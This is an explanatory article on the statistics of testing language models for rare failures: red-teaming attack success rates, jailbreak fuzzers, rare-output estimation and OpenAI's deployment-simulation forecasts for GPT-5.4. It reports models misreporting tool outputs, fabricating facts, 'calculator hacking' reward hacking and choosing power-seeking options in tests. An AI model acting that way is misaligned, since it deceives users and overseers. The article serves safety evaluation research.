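A developer who knows s and e can solve the equation for the true rate:

```
f  =  (m − e) / (s − e)
```

At low failure rates, this correction requires a very precise value of e. In the example, the measured rate is 0.11 percent, and the correct value of e, 0.1 percent, gives the true rate of 0.01 percent. If the developer believes that e is 0.09 percent, the estimate doubles, and at 0.11 percent it drops to zero. Measuring e to within about 10 percent would take around 100 false alarms, which means checking some 100,000 harmless turns by hand.

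Having people read the 110 flagged turns and discard the false alarms takes much less work. This leaves only real failures, but the number of failures the judge missed is still unknown.

### From the failure rate in the test to the failure rate in use

Suppose now that the judge is perfect, every attempt counts separately and the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. The mix of inputs can still make the attack success rate a very poor forecast, as it did for the furniture shop. In this second invented example, a general-purpose assistant fails on 20 percent of attacks and on 0.01 percent of ordinary requests:

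| | Failure rate | Share of test (Q) | Share of live traffic (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 20% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.01% | 10% | 99.9% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **18%** | **0.03%** |

The failure rate in the test is 600 times the rate in production. Only one in 18,000 failures in the test comes from an ordinary request, compared with one in three in production.

The correction for the shop, which weighted each kind of conversation by its share of live traffic, also works for single inputs if the developer knows both mixtures. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate in use by Q(x) turns it into an average over the test's inputs:

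```
Σ P(x) · h(x)  =  Σ Q(x) · [ P(x) / Q(x) ] · h(x)
```

Each test result is therefore weighted by P(x)/Q(x), which is small for inputs that appear more often in the tests than in use and large for inputs that appear less often. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Zhao points out that it lets testers concentrate on inputs that are likely to cause failures and still get, from the same tests, an unbiased estimate of how often the system will fail in use.

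In the example, each attack has a weight of 0.1/90, or about 0.001, and each ordinary request has a weight of 99.9/10, or about 10. The average under Q is then

```
90% × (0.1/90) × 20%  +  10% × (99.9/10) × 0.01%  =  0.02% + 0.01%  =  0.03%
```

which is the correct rate.

Weighting corrects for the test's mix of inputs, but the estimate from a single run can still be far from this average because the run includes so few ordinary requests. A run of 1,000 inputs contains 900 attacks, about 180 of which succeed, and these contribute 0.02 percentage points to the estimate. The other 100 inputs are ordinary requests, and the chance that at least one of them causes a failure is about 1 percent. In about 99 runs out of 100, the developer will see no such failure and estimate a failure rate of 0.02 percent. In the remaining run, a single failure with a weight of 10 will push the estimate above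 1 percent. The estimates average 0.03 percent across runs, but no single run gives that figure.

The correction fails if Q never draws some of the inputs that occur in use. Q(x) is zero for those inputs, so P(x)/Q(x) is undefined, and their failures never enter the average. If the test in the example had contained only attacks, correct weighting would give 0.02 percent. That estimate would leave out the third of failures that come from ordinary requests, and nothing in the results would show the omission.

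P is often unknown as well. For conventional software, Musa and Ackerman suggest special studies of existing systems to find out what users do, and Frankl and colleagues note that even a crude profile takes considerable effort. Language model researchers often lack the data to make one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical method that starts from the operational profile. The researchers had no real usage data for their experiments, so they built a stand-in from public benchmarks and weighted each subject by the size of its datasets. This is good enough for comparing statistical methods, which was their aim, but it would be useless as a forecast because the size of a dataset depends on how many questions someone collected, not on how often users ask them.

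There may be no single P. Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model together with a particular user, because two people who use the same model for different things will see different failures. The assistant in the example fails on 0.01 percent of requests inside a company where nobody attacks it, but on about 1 percent, a hundred times as often, on a public website where 5 percent of messages are attacks.

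Q can be just as hard to write down. Nobody can calculate the probability that a fuzzer or an attacker model would produce one particular prompt, and almost no prompt of any length occurs twice in live traffic. Developers therefore have to sort inputs into groups, such as attacks and ordinary requests, and compare each group's share of the test with its share of use. This assumes that the inputs in a group cause failures about as often in the test as in use, which is least likely to be true of attacks. GPT-Red, for example, was far more successful than human red-teamers in the same contest. If real attacks on the assistant succeed 3 percent of the time instead of 20, its failure rate in use is 0.013 percent, less than half the rate predicted by the weighted test.

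### Red-teaming as proof that a failure exists

Many red-teamers would reply that they never meant to predict how often a model fails in use. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and criticise only red-teaming that produces numbers for comparison. They recognise that a red-team exercise can serve as an "existence proof" by supplying examples of bad behaviour and uncovering problems nobody had thought of.

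This is a good defence of the transcripts but not of the percentages that developers publish with them. When a safety report lists an attack success rate of 18 percent for one model and 9 percent for its successor, most readers will conclude that the new model is safer, and the developer usually wants them to. That conclusion depends on all the conditions that an existence proof doesn't need.

A high attack success rate also doesn't necessarily reveal much about the model under test. Kaur points out that an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe models. If it breaks 10 percent of acceptable ones, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it breaks 85 percent of acceptable ones, a success hardly changes the odds. Kaur recommends measuring how often a procedure succeeds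 against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and also estimating how often it succeeds against acceptable models, which is harder.

Some failures, however, are so harmful that their frequency in ordinary traffic matters less than whether a determined person could cause them. Frankl and colleagues ranked bugs only by how often they cause failures and left out how much damage each failure does. If a model gives one person working instructions for a weapon, the harm is no smaller because 99.97 percent of its other replies were fine. For such failures, the share of goals reached within a fixed number of attempts is a sensible measure. A 1 percent chance per attempt gives a person who can try 100 times a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the attempts are independent and the service does not suspend the account first.

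## What does a test say about rare failures?

Many tests for rare failures end without finding any. Such a *clean result* can mean that the model is safe or that the test was too small. To isolate the effect of size, we assume for now that the test draws its inputs from live traffic, the judge makes no mistakes, and the model behaves as it would in use.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, each independent draw has a 1 − p chance of passing, and the chance that all n draws pass is (1 − p)^n. A model that sometimes fails can therefore pass every test by luck. Testers usually set the upper limit for p at the point where this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

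```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05
p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that if a model passes all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174 prompts, with 95 percent confidence. A model that fails more often than this would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 520. A service with a million conversations a day could have 5,700 failures a day and still be within the limit.

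The next table, based on Kaur's figures, shows the chance that a test finds no failures even though the model fails at the stated rate.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

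A tester needs 2,995 prompts to keep the chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand failure below 5 percent. The largest of the eight collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. The tester would need about three million for a one-in-a-million failure.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. A test of 299 prompts with no failures is enough to put a model's failure rate below 1 percent. But a developer who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23 percent.

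### Variants of one template

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many test collections have a limited number of templates with several variants of each. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse another variant of the same template, so the second refusal adds little information.

Suppose that 520 prompts consist of 52 templates with ten variants each. If all the variants of a template always had the same result, the test would amount to 52 trials, and the upper limit would be 5.6 percent instead of 0.57. Usually the results are only partly related, and statisticians use an approximate correction:

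```
effective number of prompts  =  n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )
```

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 520 prompts equivalent to 274 independent ones and raises the limit to 1.1 percent. Kaur warns that this correction is rough and recommends a model in which each template has its own failure rate. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 0.8 percent.

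This problem is worse for mutation fuzzers, because all their prompts descend from a few seeds. GPTFuzzer started with 77 templates, so 50,000 queries from it without a failure would provide far less evidence than 50,000 independent trials without one.

### How much should a clean result change a developer's mind?

An upper limit shows which failure rates a clean result makes unlikely, but not how strongly the result favours "this model is acceptable" over "this model is unsafe". Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under each hypothesis:

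```
likelihood ratio     =  [ (1 − p_unsafe) / (1 − p_acceptable) ]^n
odds after the test  =  odds before the test  ×  likelihood ratio
```

Suppose that an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is then 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one. A developer who gave the model a 50 percent chance of being unsafe before the test should now lower that to 44 percent. If the failure rates are instead 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance drops to 7 percent. The same clean result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

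Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. At the lower pair of rates, the clean result is worth 0.38 bits in favour of the model being acceptable, and a single failure in 520 prompts would be worth 0.63 bits in favour of it being unsafe. At the higher pair, the clean result is worth 3.78 bits and a single failure 2.77, and Kaur correctly concludes that the clean result is the stronger evidence. But at those rates a single failure also suggests that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times.

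How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the test has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. With the acceptable rate again at half the unsafe one, the developer needs 915 prompts with no failures for an unsafe rate of 1 percent, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent.

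A skilled attacker can provide the same evidence in far fewer trials. Kaur applies the likelihood ratio to a whole adaptive campaign, which counts as one trial. If a campaign that would break 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones fails to break a model, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is worth 3.17 bits. This lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50 to 10 percent. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this if unsafe models fail on 0.1 percent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 percent. If the campaign would also break 85 percent of acceptable models, the same result is worth only 0.58 bits and lowers the chance from 50 to 40 percent.

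These success rates are illustrative. Real ones are hard to obtain, partly because a developer may have few models known to be unsafe to try the campaign on. If a campaign succeeds against all ten of ten unsafe models, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a lower limit of 74 percent for its true success rate. If the rate is 74 percent for unsafe models and 10 percent for acceptable ones, a failed campaign provides 1.8 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. It provides even less if the new model recognises tests better than the reference models do.

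### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

A tester can learn more from a clean result by measuring how close each input came to causing a failure. A model that refuses a request in the test might answer it once in a million runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones among many more queries:

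1. **Measure.** For each of m test queries, estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. **Convert.** Turn each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. **Fit.** Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. The top score out of 1,000 counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 event.
4. **Extend.** Follow the line to the score that one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert that score back into a probability.

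The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1, however far the line extends. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, looks like a straight line when plotted this way.

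Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest query has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A test with one reply per query would almost certainly show no failures. But the exponent halves, from −8 to −4, as the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of 10⁻², or 1 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10 percent.

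Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, a set up to 900 times larger. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions. This is much faster than sampling thousands of replies, but it ignores every other way to give the same information.

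The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been much further off. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made no practical difference. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

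In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked fairly well without an attacker. The researchers used it to forecast the highest probability, across 100,000 different system prompts, that a model would choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points. However, answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

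Risk can add up over many queries even when no single query is dangerous, as it does over an attacker's repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply, and their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A popular chatbot answers billions of queries, so a forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to extend at least a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the line can extend this far, but they could not check because generating that many test queries would cost too much. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they assumed that Q equals P and dealt only with the difference in size. Such a forecast does not cover attackers who change their queries in response to the model.

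### Why the forecasts can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives one reason why the method tends to overestimate risk. The method treats the top score out of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 event, but a sample of 1,000 sometimes includes a one-in-10,000 query. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the top query is about 1.8 times as rare as the method assumes, so the line makes high scores look more common than they are. This may help explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34 percent of the time, compared with about half for an unbiased method.

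A more serious error in the other direction occurs when the test misses a rare kind of input. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that almost always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing no such query, and a line fitted to the other queries would not reveal the trick. Among 100,000 queries in production, about ten will use it.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates with real user prompts. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Developers therefore can't rely on the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

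Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no formula can forecast the rare scores from the common ones alone. They propose changing the model instead. Their training repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test and a large "deployment", makes a forecast from the test, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. In an artificial game in which users try to extract a password from a small model, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it about threefold.

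The training needs a deployment-sized set of inputs to start from, and the researchers tested it only on the kinds of inputs used in training. A model can also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies from another model trained the same way for this and found no leaks.

### Measuring the chance of a rare reply

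The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a tiny probability by sampling takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much harmful output a few samples can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6 percent of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request but less safe after about 1,000.

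Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed. The previous section used it to correct for the mix of inputs, but here the input stays the same and the replies come from a different model. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the target by adding a fixed pattern to its internal values, which makes refusals less likely. They sample k replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

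```
estimate  =  (1/k)  Σ  [ p_original(reply) / p_unsafe(reply) ]  ·  harmful(reply)
```

The last factor is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0002. Out of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful reply.

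In practice the weights vary widely, because the probability of a long reply is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If the unsafe version writes very differently from the original, a few replies can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two models close together by blending their word probabilities, or by having the unsafe version generate only the beginning of a reply and the original generate the rest. They try different settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the combination that should give the most stable estimates.

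With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary samples. By the rule of three, the probability of a harmful reply to one of those requests could be as high as 0.03 percent. The study also reports much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling on this scale could not confirm.

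The exact probability of a harmful reply to one request may be a poor guide to the probability for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most harmful rewording. A tester who measures only the original wording could therefore badly underestimate the risk from users who ask the same thing in their own words.

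The researchers then used the estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. They seem to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both parts. This makes the result weaker evidence about entirely new requests.

Pernice and Aranguri blend the original model with a version that no longer refuses, and measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request. In their experiments, the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model increased. If a blend complies 10 percent of the time when half of it is the original model, and 1 percent of the time at three-quarters, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.1 percent for the original model alone.

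They tested this on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to tell which requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling lacked the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to keep the models close. The score also measures how well the method ranks requests, and the ranking could be right even if every predicted rate were ten times too high.

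Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't use them on a commercial service that returns only the model's replies. They also need a judge, whose false alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Both studies used relatively small open models and single-message requests, so it is unclear how well the methods work for agents that carry out long tasks.

### What software fuzzers estimate when they find nothing

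Software testers judge a run with no failures differently, by how often it is still turning up something new. The mathematics comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who needed to estimate the probability of an event that had not yet happened when they were working on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. *STADS* (2018), by the software security researcher Marcel Böhme, applies their method to fuzzing. It treats a fuzzer like a biologist who catches animals to find out which species live in a forest. Each path through the program is a species, and each execution of the program is a catch.

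The Good-Turing estimate is

```
chance that the next run shows something new  ≈  (species seen exactly once) / (number of runs)
```

Suppose 10,000 runs have found 300 different paths, 20 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next run takes a new path is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent, because any one of those 20 runs would have shown something new if it had come last. Triggering an undiscovered bug also counts as something new, so the chance that the next run finds an undiscovered bug should be no higher than 0.2 percent.

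For the same 10,000 runs, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit on the failure rate, 0.03 percent. The Good-Turing figure is lower only if fewer than three paths occurred exactly once, but it also shows whether more testing is worthwhile. A test with 2,000 paths seen only once is still finding new paths, while one with none has probably seen nearly everything its current inputs can reach.

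One run usually covers many pieces of code, which can inflate the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the *runs* that contain at least one such element, here three, so the estimate is 3 in 100. On eight real programs, the median error of this version was a fifth of the original's.

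A feedback-guided fuzzer causes the opposite error. The Good-Turing estimate assumes every run draws from the same mix of inputs, but the fuzzer saves inputs that reach new code and builds on them. Suppose one run in 10,000 reaches a hidden part of the program, and one in ten of those runs triggers a bug. At first, the chance of finding the bug is 1 in 100,000 per run. Once the fuzzer has saved an input that reaches the hidden part and uses it for half of its runs, the chance is 1 in 20, or 5,000 times as high. An estimate based on the earlier runs would not account for this increase.

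Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. They found that the usual estimates of residual risk are substantially too low for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who stops fuzzing when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might have to continue for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. The researchers also developed estimates that account for the bias.

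For a language model, the tester also has to decide what counts as a species. If every different wording counts as a new species, almost every reply occurs only once, and the estimate stays close to 100 percent. If the only categories are "refused" and "complied", a run with many refusals and no failures gives an estimate of zero. Neither figure is useful, and there is no agreed set of categories in between.

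Even a good estimate applies only to the fuzzer's own inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, if the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. An attacker with a better search can find far more. For example, none of LLM-Fuzzer's initial templates worked against GPT-3.5. Applying the rule of three to the 7,700 combinations of template and question would have put the model's failure rate below 0.04 percent, but the fuzzer then found a template that worked on 89 percent of the questions.

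## Have predictions made before release been checked afterwards?

A test with realistic inputs, a good judge and enough runs can still forecast production behaviour wrongly. To check its forecast for GPT-5.4, OpenAI wrote it down before releasing the model in March 2026, then measured the same thing in production. Williams and colleagues published the comparison in June. They also worked out what their method would have predicted for two earlier models.

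### How deployment simulation works

The forecasts came from *deployment simulation*, which uses no invented attacks. It replays conversations that people had with the current model and lets the unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI had published an early version in December 2025, which OpenAI says could predict whether failure rates would rise very significantly. The full method has five steps:

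1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply in surroundings as close to production as possible.
3. **Audit.** A program searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
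4. **Forecast.** The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions and count how often each kind occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the same judge reads real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates.

In the notation used so far, with x as the opening of a conversation,

```
forecast  =  Σ P_old(x) · h_replay(x)
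outcome   =  Σ P_new(x) · h_prod(x)
```

The test distribution Q is live traffic from a few weeks or months earlier. The method covers one reply at a time, so it doesn't capture how users would react to what the new model wrote. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and any use by OpenAI employees or business accounts. They also left out the programming agent Codex and all traffic from companies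 that build products on OpenAI's models, so the results don't cover systems like the furniture shop's assistant.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly involve deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 Thinking judged every reply, both in the replays and in real use. Using the same judge makes the comparison fair, but it also means the forecast is of how often the judge will flag a reply, and at such low failure rates some of the flags may be false alarms.

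### The registration and its corrections

Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues put their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules in a public registry, so that they could not choose a flattering comparison later. They planned to compare deployment simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting:

- **No change.** The new model fails as often as the old one did in production.
- **Hard prompts.** OpenAI's Production Benchmarks contain prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For each kind of failure, the researchers fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, between three earlier models' scores on these prompts and their failure rates in use. They then read off a rate for GPT-5.4.

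OpenAI selected these prompts adversarially, but no program mutated them or searched for stronger versions, so the study provides only indirect evidence about fuzzers. Williams and colleagues did not test a fuzzer, but there is little reason to expect better forecasts from one, because its inputs are usually further from ordinary conversation than these prompts are.

To score a forecast p against a measured rate q, they used a standard measure of how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is right:

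```
loss  =  − [ q · ln p  +  (1 − q) · ln(1 − p) ]
```

The loss is lowest when p equals q. A twofold error in a failure's rate adds about ten times as much to the loss if the failure is ten times as common, so the average loss mostly reflects errors on common failures.

For each kind of failure, the researchers subtracted the simpler method's loss from that of deployment simulation. They then calculated how often the average difference would be at least as good for deployment simulation as the one they observed if the signs of the individual differences were random. The hard prompts cover nine kinds of failure, so there are 512 possible combinations of signs. In the final analysis, 24 of these gave an average at least that good, so p is 24/512, or 0.047.

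The forecasts changed once and the analysis changed again after that:

| Stage | Against "no change" (20 kinds of failure) | Against hard prompts (9 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised on 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Analysis corrected after the outcomes were known | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The March forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The researchers therefore made the revised forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

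After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had favoured deployment simulation. One had made the forecasts from hard prompts worse than they should have been. The other had made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was, because the researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting both mistakes removed most of deployment simulation's apparent advantage.

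The final analysis does not support the claim that deployment simulation predicts better than assuming that nothing changes. The p-value for its advantage over hard prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. By contrast, OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and does not mention the revision or the corrections.

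The dates are also slightly unclear. Williams and colleagues say they registered the first forecasts on 6 March, before release, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March. This hardly affects the test, because measurements did not begin until 12 March.

### Did failures become more or less common?

Deployment simulation looks much better at predicting the direction of a change. Williams and colleagues compared each model with its predecessor, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on the nine kinds of failure that the hard prompts cover. In 13 cases, the rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 20 kinds of failure, deployment simulation predicted the right direction for 84 percent of changes this large.

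The hard prompts did about as well as a coin toss, but three of their six misses concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the hard prompts were right in 7 out of 10 and deployment simulation in 9 out of 10. The gap between the two methods is therefore partly due to extremism prompts that had become too easy to show differences between models.

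Deployment simulation's one wrong prediction was that sexual content would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The hard prompts also predicted a fall. For that pair of models, deployment simulation predicted a fall in all nine kinds of failure, and the hard prompts predicted a fall in every kind except extremism.

A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so 12 out of 13 is not the chance that a given prediction is right. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The changes that the method itself predicted are more useful to look at. According to the published figures, deployment simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. In one of those 10, it predicted that unsafe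 replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80 percent, but they fell by about 10 percent.

These numbers are small, and the cases are not independent, because the same kinds of failure recur for each new model. The results still suggest that a large predicted change deserves a developer's attention before release.

### How close were the predicted rates?

The next table shows some of the revised forecasts for GPT-5.4. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

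| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
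| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, whereas a prediction of no change would have missed it.

According to OpenAI's announcement, the forecasts for the three models were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

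Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of failure are always far more common than others, so even a poor forecast will put them in roughly the right order and can achieve a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for "no change".

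Deployment simulation had a lower loss than "no change" for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but a higher loss on average. Three rows of the table account for most of this. Its loss was much higher for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much lower for misreported tools. Without fabricated facts, its average loss would have been lower than that of "no change". The result depends too much on a few common failures to show which method is better, so it doesn't support deployment simulation.

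The researchers give two reasons for the result. GPT-5.4 fails about as often as GPT-5.2 for many kinds of failure, and the simulation has a fairly constant bias that matters most where rates changed little. Deployment simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This split is somewhat circular, since assuming no change is bound to be less accurate where rates changed more.

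Hard prompts were worse than deployment simulation at predicting failure rates; simulation had the lower loss for six of the nine kinds of failure. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

Five of deployment simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, so a developer who relied on them would have expected a safer model than users received.

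### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had looked something up. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI counts it as a form of reward hacking. Deployment simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and more than three times the GPT-5.2 rate. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

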